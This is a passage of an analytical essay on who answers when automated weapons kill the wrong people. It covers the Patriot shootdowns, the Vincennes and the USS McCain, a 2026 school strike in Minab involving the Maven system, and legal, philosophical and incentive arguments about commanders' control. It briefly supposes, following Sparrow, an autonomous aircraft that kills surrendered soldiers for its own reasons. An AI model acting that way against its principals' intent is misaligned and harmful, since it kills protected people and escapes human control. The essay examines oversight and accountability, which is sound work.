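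Ten days later, on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 from central Iraq back to his aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery misidentified his plane as an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Then a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The centre ordered the launch of two interceptors, which killed White.

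The second battery used the same type of radar and software, so its report was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. If Patriot tended to misclassify a certain kind of flight path as a missile's, both batteries could easily make the same mistake.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had faced nine attacking ballistic missiles in airspace that coalition aircraft also used for about 41,000 flights. If its software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would be right about 99.995% of friendly flights, and a crew could watch thousands of them without seeing an error. Over 41,000 flights, though, it would make about two such errors. Counting the nine real missiles, about two of its eleven targets would be friendly.

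This matches the record of the American batteries, which engaged eleven targets and hit friendly aircraft twice, or 18% of the time. The real error rate is unknown because many flights never came near a battery. But the arithmetic shows how crews could have good reason to trust the software in general and still need to doubt its instructions to fire.

The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the coalition's encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that no one had properly fixed the problem.

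### Who answered for the Patriot deaths

Some early explanations pointed to the crews. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on an Army briefing that listed a weakness in Patriot's operators. According to the briefing, twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded their ability to track other aircraft.

US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, announced its findings on the Tornado in May 2004. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Centcom blamed the misidentification on the British aircraft's transponder, which had failed. Centcom found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the Army charged and disciplined no one. The same day, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that "no single cause was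 to blame". The British summary lists the transponder as one of several contributory factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and communications. What each account said was accurate, but the American one was less critical of the Army.

Centcom took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and again decided that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

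The Army first considered whether the crews were to blame, then shifted its attention away from them. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns because he worried about the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train.

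They concluded that the Army had created the problem over many years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed this and the crews' training did not cover it. That training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions in the chain that decided whether to fire. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley warned against too heavily blaming operators who had, in one sense, done what the Army taught them. He called the habit they had learned automation bias.

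The crews' control was therefore close to nominal, because they could hold fire but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. Elish describes people in a moral crumple zone the same way, but these crews did not end up taking the blame. The technology's reputation survived quite well, since the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" overall.

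Sparing the crews did not ensure that the Army fixed the causes. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team again saw "all-too-frequent" simulated friendly fire under conditions similar to those in Iraq. The request to release the software for use took little account of the trouble crews had had with it.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised combat system that tracks aircraft with radar and guides missiles to them. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

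Aegis had tracked the plane correctly, recording a steady climb and a civilian identification code. But sailors in the ship's combat centre reported that the plane was descending and speeding up towards them, and one thought he had detected a code used by Iran's F-14 fighters. The equipment reading the codes was probably still pointed at the airport, which military aircraft also used, and had picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground.

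The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. When he asked for information, crew members gave him wrong answers even though their consoles had the correct data. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

The machine was right and the crew were wrong, but the displays made changes in altitude hard to follow. The large displays in the combat centre did not show altitude. To tell whether a plane was climbing, a sailor had to read its altitude off a small screen, read it again later and compare the numbers, in the middle of a gun battle. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large displays.

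The crew still had more control than the Patriot crews did, because correct information was available to them. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. This comparison approximates the test of putting other competent people in the same position, but the Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time.

In its first account, on the day of the shootdown, the Pentagon falsely said that the plane had been descending towards the ship and was outside the commercial air corridor. It blamed neither the crew nor the machine. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later endorsed Fogarty's findings of crew error but held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle.

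The Navy disciplined nobody. One senior commander recommended a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci overruled him. Rogers stayed in command until the following year and received the Legion of Merit for his time as captain. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

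Relatives had also sued the American government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). American law bars suits against the government over the military's combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the contractors. The makers of Aegis, unlike Tesla or Airbus, therefore never had to defend their displays at trial.

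The accident became a standard example in the study of human error, but Hawley found no mention of it in the Patriot programme's human-factors documents, even though the crews of the two systems faced similar demands.

In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship's captain "was relieved from his post in January 2025", and that the Navy declined to say what other action it had taken. Navies use "relieved" for both routine handovers and dismissals, so the word alone does not show that he lost his job over the shootdown.

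### USS John S. McCain

The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain was only loosely a failure of automation, because the ship's computerised steering system made no decisions. But its touch screens confused the people using them, and the Navy prosecuted two crew members.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the McCain was overtaking a tanker in the crowded Singapore Strait. At 5:19, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, noticed the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed. He ordered a second sailor to take over the speed controls at the next console, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

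While making the switch, one of the sailors accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current. When his console stopped responding, he reported that he had lost steering, and the ship began turning left. The crew then tried to slow down but at first slowed only one of the two propellers, because the controls were not linked, and this tightened the turn. The ship swung in front of the tanker at 5:24, and the collision killed ten of the McCain's sailors.

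The steering had worked the whole time from the next console, according to GlobalSpec's summary of the federal investigation. The crew had about three minutes to discover this. They were running the system in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, and several sailors on the bridge had come from another ship with different controls.

Sanchez had control over some of what went wrong. Navy policy called for a larger and more experienced watch team in such waters, but he had delayed calling it up even though three of his officers had raised the issue. The sailors at the controls had much less control over what happened. They could have fixed the problem by pressing the right part of a screen, but only if they understood what had gone wrong.

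The Navy disciplined people at several levels. Two days after the collision, it dismissed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the Seventh Fleet. It initially charged Sanchez with negligent homicide, among other offences. In May 2018, he pleaded guilty to negligence, Professional Mariner reported, and received a letter of reprimand and a fine. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training sailors on the steering controls, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and lost a rank. The Navy also announced non-judicial punishment for four other crew members.

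A year later, in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the bridge team's confusion and the backup mode only as contributing factors. In its findings, reproduced by PassageMaker, the NTSB said the design of the touch screens had made the operators' errors more likely.

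Five months later, the same agency did the reverse in the Uber case, naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The difference may be reasonable, since the sailors were trying to steer the ship and Vasquez was looking away from the road. But both employers had failed to prepare and supervise their operators properly, and the agency named that failure as the probable cause only in the ship's case.

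Butler comes closest in this case to being in a moral crumple zone. He accepted punishment for inadequate training on one ship, although the NTSB thought the Navy as a whole had failed to ensure proper training. The people who designed or bought the touch screens received no public sanction. After a survey found that sailors preferred physical throttles, the Navy decided to put them back on its destroyers from 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*.

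### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). People selected the site and approved the strike.

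The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. What the public knows comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on officials who would not give their names. They described several failures that added up:

- The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images show that walls separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017.
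- One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault, with more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours, left little time for checking.
- Some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the artificial intelligence in the Maven Smart System.

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff plan and coordinate operations. Before the war, it cut some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Analysts, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike, but if they all rely on the same wrong entry, their agreement adds little evidence that the target is right. The two Patriot batteries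 that confirmed each other's mistake had a similar problem.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, which has reportedly caught some. Staff evidently thought they had this safeguard before anyone had built it, though this does not prove that Maven should have had it earlier.

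The Pentagon had also cut many of its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school. Centcom's one remaining specialist would have needed 250 hours to check 1,000 targets at 15 minutes each. The officials said such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

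CNN's reporting, relayed in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*, puts more of the responsibility on senior commanders. CNN's sources said that databases contained warnings about badly outdated intelligence on Iranian targets, and that the commanders bypassed those warnings to save time. If this happened with the school, the commanders had real control and chose not to use it. Junior staff who thought Maven would catch stale data had less control. Both accounts could be correct, since they may describe different people.

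People who cite "overreliance on AI" are mostly blaming the staff who used it, though they can sound as if they are blaming the machine. The phrase also draws attention away from whoever set the pace of the assault and cut the civilian-protection teams. Without the full report, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much Maven mattered compared with those decisions, so it would be premature to call Minab an AI failure.

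The inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate had each drafted provisions to force the report's release to Congress. None of these accounts mentions anyone being disciplined.

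President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The mission's report is not binding, and it does not settle whether any individual commander could be held legally liable.

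### Mostly, nobody answers

Three of the four completed cases, the two Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes, ended without any public sanction. In the fourth, the McCain collision, those punished included a commander, his fleet commander and a chief petty officer, as well as lower-ranking crew members. None of these cases is quite like Vasquez's, in which only the operator was convicted.

Many people contributed to the Patriot deaths, including those who knew from tests that the system misclassified aircraft and did too little about it, so the deaths do not show a responsibility gap. The Army identified many of the failures but punished no one for them.

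The setting probably affects who is blamed more than the degree of automation does. The crews of the Patriot batteries and the Vincennes fired in what they took to be self-defence during combat, where services give their people wide latitude. The McCain was on a peacetime voyage, and navies have long held captains answerable for collisions. Convicting soldiers who had followed their training would also have called that training into question, which made the Patriot cases awkward for the Army. The prosecutors who charged Vasquez had no similar interest in defending Uber's decisions.

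Lethal mistakes in combat seem to bring mild punishment or none, even when no automated system failed. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the military punished nobody.

These are a few famous American cases, and they leave out quieter ways a service can end a career, such as a poor evaluation or a missed promotion. Other countries may also be stricter. Even so, these cases weaken the claim that commanders have much to fear when an automated weapon kills the wrong people. Officers may still fear punishment more than the cases warrant, especially if they remember Sanchez better than Rogers.

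| Case | What the system did | What the people supervising it could know and do | Public blame | Public sanctions | Findings on design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Could hold fire, but had a minute or less and no wider picture of air traffic | The Tornado's transponder (US account); several causes (British account) | None | Classification criteria too broad; operation too automatic |
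| F/A-18, 2003 | Misclassified a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile | Could hold fire, but two batteries and the command centre agreed on the error | Misidentification by the crews and command centre | None | Misclassification known from earlier tests; too little operator control |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Had the correct altitude and code on board, but under four minutes during a battle | Iran, then crew error | None | Large displays did not show altitude |
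| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Allowed an accidental transfer of steering | Could steer from the next console, but had three minutes and poor training | Captain and crew, then the Navy's oversight | Captain and a chief convicted; fleet commander dismissed; lesser punishment for others | Touch screens made errors more likely; backup mode removed a safeguard |
| Minab, 2026 | Helped staff turn outdated intelligence into recommended targets | Could reject the target, and satellite images showed changes, but planning was rushed | The US military, including commanders and staff who relied on Maven | None reported by mid-October 2026 | No official findings published; Palantir denies fault and has added checks |

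## Can a commander fairly be held responsible for a weapon he could not control?

A commander who orders or authorises the use of an autonomous weapon may have real control over it until launch and very little afterwards. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks spotted from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones may start hunting for them one at a time. If their attacks then violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

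Suppose the drones mistake a line of civilian lorries for the missing tanks and destroy it. The commander could face a war crimes court, a trial under his own country's military law, or the end of his career. These require very different amounts of proof.

### What a war crimes court would need

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must generally prove intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read that phrase as requiring near certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough. A commander who expected the drones to hit only tanks did not intend to attack civilians, even if he was careless.

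Repeated use complicates this a little. If each launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting civilians by mistake, a commander who orders 5,000 launches can be over 99% sure that it will happen at least once. But anyone planning a long artillery campaign also expects some civilian deaths. The law forbids aiming at civilians and launching attacks expected to harm them excessively compared with the military advantage. Expecting an occasional mistake breaks neither rule. The commander would be in far more trouble if he kept launching the drones after learning that they were picking out lorries.

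Some courts have accepted proof of less than intent. In the case of General Stanislav Galić, whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

Command responsibility, the doctrine in Article 28, looks more promising for a prosecutor. It makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. However, the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Drones cannot form an intention, so they cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The doctrine still covers crimes by the people who operate the weapon, so if a lieutenant deliberately sent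 the swarm against civilians, his superior could be liable.

The requirement of effective control matters because courts have not always insisted on it. In December 1945, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. His lawyers said that he had neither ordered nor known about them, and that the American offensive had cut his communications. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the Americans were condemning Yamashita for losing control that they themselves had tried to destroy. Lawyers still argue about how much he knew, but if Murphy was right, Yamashita was blamed for soldiers he could not control, much as a person in a moral crumple zone is blamed for a machine.

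The ICC's appeal judges were more cautious in 2018. By three votes to two, they acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to what he could realistically do from another country.

### Negligence and lost careers

The United States has not joined the ICC, so an American commander is more likely to face his own military's courts. Dereliction of duty requires proof that he had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Neither that offence nor negligent homicide, the charge the Navy first brought against the captain of the McCain, requires intent to harm anyone.

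These offences could apply to a commander who did not bother to ask whether the tanks had moved, or who let the drones search a much larger area than necessary. But prosecutors have to show that a reasonably careful officer would have acted differently. If the commander checked everything he could and the software failed anyway, he should be acquitted.

A military service can end a commander's career without proving that he committed an offence. The US Navy regularly removes officers because of a "loss of confidence" in their ability to command. Its regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility as "absolute", and Army policy makes commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. After the USS John S. McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the fleet commander long before it finished investigating.

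A navy has good reasons to dismiss a captain without first proving fault. It cannot leave someone it no longer trusts in charge of a warship while lawyers argue about negligence. Losing a command is also much less serious than going to prison, and officers know the rule when they accept the job. Still, the public may take a dismissal as a finding of fault, even though the navy does not have to establish that the officer could have prevented the failure. Criminal law therefore gives a commander who lacked control more protection than the navy does.

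### The American rule on human judgment

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The design of both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

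The directive does not define "appropriate", which a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls a flexible term. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not require human judgement at the moment the weapon selects its target, and does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The article argues that the important human decision is the authorisation of force before launch, since soldiers don't continuously supervise many conventional weapons either. An artillery shell is one such weapon, but it cannot search for a different target.

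The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Personnel also remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. The directive gives duties to both the commander and the people who built the weapon, but it does not specify who is responsible if they all took appropriate care and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

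Some of its requirements would give a commander real control. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit his intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. A swarm designed this way might have prompted its operator for new instructions when the tanks scattered, if someone had set its limits tightly enough.

Most new autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The swarm's makers could describe it as semi-autonomous because a human chose the tank formation, but that is much less convincing once the formation breaks up and the drones start searching for individual vehicles. The commander could then be supervising a weapon that had become more autonomous than anyone had approved.

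A commander also depends on others to tell him how the weapon behaves. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons and other military tools. Officials on four projects said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so these gaps may close, but if they do not, commanders will have to take risks that nobody has measured.

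The rule may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon has apparently not published a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

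The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If that changes, Congress can still make commanders ultimately responsible by law, but that alone will not give them the time or information they need to control these systems.

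### Robert Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using fully autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does so for its own reasons, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction.

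His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, because the machine learns from experience and makes choices they could not predict. They may even have warned the military about this.
3. The commander cannot, because the more the machine decides for itself, the less his orders determine what it does.
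4. The machine cannot, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
5. Since nobody else is a plausible candidate, using the weapon is unjust.

Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Andreas Matthias had already named the general problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

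The first premise is the most controversial. Sparrow thought we owe it even to our enemies to have someone answer for killing them. The political theorist Elke Schwarz defends a similar idea in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as human beings and not as data points. She thinks research on the responsibility gap has not resolved it because so much of the work on "responsible AI" concentrates on legal compliance, and lawful conduct is not always ethical. She also wants us to ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Queen Mary University of London, where she teaches, quotes her as warning against AI taking lives "when no human can be held responsible for that decision".

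Schwarz explains why an acquittal may not settle the matter for the families of the people in the lorries. But if responsibility means answering to the families, the commander could do some of that without being guilty of anything. He could explain what happened, admit that his unit killed their relatives and help them get compensation. Sparrow's argument depends on the stronger claim that somebody must deserve blame.

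Sparrow's claim that using a weapon is unjust if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes is hard to accept as an absolute rule. If a well-maintained bomb veers off course because a part breaks, there may be nobody to blame, yet few people would conclude that using the bomb was unjust. Sparrow can reply that the bomb did not choose its victims. A different objection comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who in 2009 set out a design meant to make autonomous weapons ethically more reliable than human soldiers (Dubber and Lazar, 2025, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*). Nobody has shown that such a weapon would work in a real war. If one did, and it killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would, it would be hard to justify the additional deaths from using soldiers just so that someone could be blamed.

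The premise about commanders is also weaker for current weapons than for the one Sparrow imagined. A drone that mistakes a lorry for a tank has made the kind of error engineers can test for, rather than formed a plan of its own.

### "He chose to launch it"

One reply to Sparrow is that the commander could have chosen not to use the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) develops this reply with the example of a fully automated car factory. Its robots do all the work, but they start only when a person presses a button, and then they cannot stop until they finish the car or fail. However cleverly they adapt, they never start without a human decision. On this view, an AI system never leaves its user's care the way children eventually leave their parents'. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon likewise chooses to do so knowing that it may make mistakes, so he can deserve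 blame when it does.

In *KI im Krieg*, an interview with the Austrian magazine trend, the ethicist Benedikt Bussmann would hold responsible whoever deployed the system knowing that they could not fully control it. This view is convenient for the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which he recently joined, because it sells weapons for others to use. But Bussmann also says that developers make moral decisions and that everyone involved should answer for their own part.

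A person who presses a start button controls whether a process begins, but not what it produces. Calderonio comes close to admitting this. In one version of the factory story, a part is missing and the robots redesign the car without it. He says it "may be too much" to put all the responsibility for the result on the person who pressed the button, who could neither foresee nor control the change. He claims only to have narrowed the responsibility gap, not necessarily to have closed it.

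I think the reply works better if it blames the commander for the risk he took, rather than for whatever the weapon then did. How much blame he deserves for the lorries would depend on what he knew:

- If he had been told, correctly, that the drones attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 launches, and the tanks were about to overrun a town, launching may have been justified. Commanders take comparable risks with artillery.
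- If the testers had told him 1 in 1,000 but the true rate against scattered vehicles was 1 in 20, most of the blame belongs to them or to whoever approved the weapon on their evidence.
- If he knew that nobody had tested the drones against scattered vehicles, and he had a safer weapon available, he was at fault. He did not need to foresee the lorries in particular.

The commander in the last example would have been just as reckless if the drones had found only tanks. But people would have been much less likely to notice, because a gamble that succeeds rarely leads to an inquiry.

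This leaves a smaller responsibility gap than Sparrow's, limited to deaths that occur even though the developers tested the weapon properly, reported the results honestly and gave it to a commander who used it with care. Such deaths will be more common if weapons keep learning after their tests, or if armies use them in places unlike the test range.

### Taking responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed closing the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to its actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In return for the prestige of high office, the person gives up some freedom, because their future depends on events they cannot predict.

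People already agree to take responsibility for things they do not control. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must repay it if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor did nothing wrong, and government ministers sometimes resign over mistakes they knew nothing about. Requiring a general to sign for a weapon, and so accept responsibility for what it does, would also give him a reason to read the test results first. If no general will sign, the army should probably not use the weapon.

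But signing an agreement to take the blame can more easily give a general a duty to pay or resign than make him guilty. A father who agrees to take the blame for his son's speeding does not become a reckless driver. If the general did nothing wrong, imprisoning him for the deaths would still be unjust.

The agreement also has to be free, and military life makes that doubtful. Suppose a colonel learns that he must sign for the drone swarm before he can take command of a brigade. If he refuses, he loses the promotion he has worked towards for 20 years. He did not design the drones, he cannot change them, and his superiors will order him to use them anyway. If he signs, the agreement could make a moral crumple zone official, because the army has chosen its scapegoat before the accident, and the developers and his superiors can point to his consent.

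It would be fairer to ask for a signature accepting responsibility from someone who can see the test results, demand more tests, ground the weapon and refuse to sign without being punished. The three officials who approve new weapons under Directive 3000.09 come closer to having these powers than a brigade commander does. However, the directive requires only their approval and doesn't ask them to promise to answer for what happens later.

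*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes a related arrangement for decisions about whether to resort to force. Another actor would take responsibility for what a machine decides, and oversight bodies would have a formal role. A committee would be harder to scapegoat than a single officer, but because it has many members, it could bring back the problem of many hands that the proposal is supposed to address.

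A signature or a computer log can at least show who authorised an attack. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing this traceability with accountability. A perfect record of the swarm's launch would identify the commander, but it would not show whether he had any good reason to doubt the drones.

### How a gap becomes a crumple zone

Suppose an inquiry finds that the commander acted carefully and lost control only after the launch, when the drones began to search. It may blame nobody for the lorries, which leaves the responsibility gap open and the families with no one to hold to account. Or his service may dismiss him because it has lost confidence in him, which puts him in a moral crumple zone. He had the same control in both cases, and only other people's response differed.

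When nobody has been held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon, families want an answer, politicians want to show that they have acted, and the commander's name is on the order. Requiring proof of fault protects him, but it can leave the public with nobody to hold responsible. Dropping that requirement gives them someone to blame without making the weapon any easier to control. State compensation could help the families without condemning him, though it would not satisfy people who agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer for the deaths.

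The inquiry might instead find that developers or senior officials had known about the problem and done nothing. Then there is no responsibility gap, but the commander can still end up in a crumple zone. The possible outcomes are:

| | Nobody takes the blame | The commander takes the blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody deserves it** | The responsibility gap stays open | The crumple zone hides the gap |
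| **Developers or senior officials deserve it** | They escape blame, as they did after the Patriot shootdowns | The crumple zone protects them |

Investigators can easily mistake a case in the bottom row for one in the top row. The launch order shows what the commander decided, but the evidence about everyone else is in test reports and approval papers, which the military may keep secret. If investigators had looked only at the minute before the Patriot crews fired, they could have concluded that nobody was to blame. Hawley's team reached a different conclusion because they went back to the operational tests.

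## Does the prospect of blame make commanders demand real control?

An officer who expects to answer for a weapon's mistakes has good reason to want the power to test it, limit it and stop it. If the commander with the drone swarm knows that a mistaken strike on a line of lorries could end his career, he might insist on a trial against scattered vehicles, a smaller search area and a recall signal that works over the target. On this view, even slightly unfair blame does some good, because it gives him a motive to ask awkward questions before the launch.

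But asking for more control has drawbacks for a commander. Trials take time, a smaller search area lets some tanks escape, and superiors who want the drones in use may resent the delay. Asking also has to get him something useful to be worthwhile.

### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An officer can take a post in which he will answer for an autonomous system. The post is worth V to him. There is a chance p that the system makes a serious error, and he can stop a share c of such errors. If he fails to stop one, the chance that he gets the blame is q, and blame costs him b. Taking the post with nominal control is then worth:

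V − p(1 − c)qb

Real control raises c but takes time, effort and goodwill worth k to him, so he subtracts k as well. Declining the post is worth 0.

Suppose that V = 6, p = 0.1, b = 100 and k = 2, and that nominal control lets him stop one error in ten (c = 0.1). In the first case below, nominal control is worth 6 − (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 100) = 3.3.

| Case | Nominal control | Real control | What he does |
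|---|---|---|---|
| Blame is unlikely (q = 0.3) and real control stops 60% of errors | 3.3 | 2.8 | Accepts nominal control |
| Blame is likely (q = 0.8) and real control stops 60% of errors | −1.2 | 0.8 | Demands real control |
| Blame is likely (q = 0.8) but "real" control stops only 20% of errors | −1.2 | −2.4 | Declines the post |
| Real control stops 60% of errors, but taking it raises q from 0.3 to 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 | Keeps his distance |

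The first two cases support the argument. With these numbers, the officer starts to prefer real control once the chance of blame passes 40%.

In the third case, the control on offer is barely real, and no amount of blame would make the commander demand it. Blame heavy enough to make it worth demanding would also make him decline the post. Heavy blame can backfire even where control works. If b doubled to 200 in the second case, real control would be worth −2.4 to him and he would decline the post.

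In the fourth case, the officer who tests the system, sets its limits and holds the stop switch becomes the obvious person to blame. Taking control would cut the chance of an unstopped error from 9% to 4% but raise his own chance of being blamed from 2.7% to 3.2%, so he would avoid it even if it had no other drawback for him. Real officers may face a similar incentive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. An officer who overrides a system and gets it wrong might therefore be blamed more than one who lets it run.

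So blame motivates an officer to seek control only where control can work and taking it does not make him much easier to blame. The most realistic case depends partly on q. If the mild outcomes for officers after the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns are typical, q is low and the first case may be the most realistic, although officers may believe the risk is higher.

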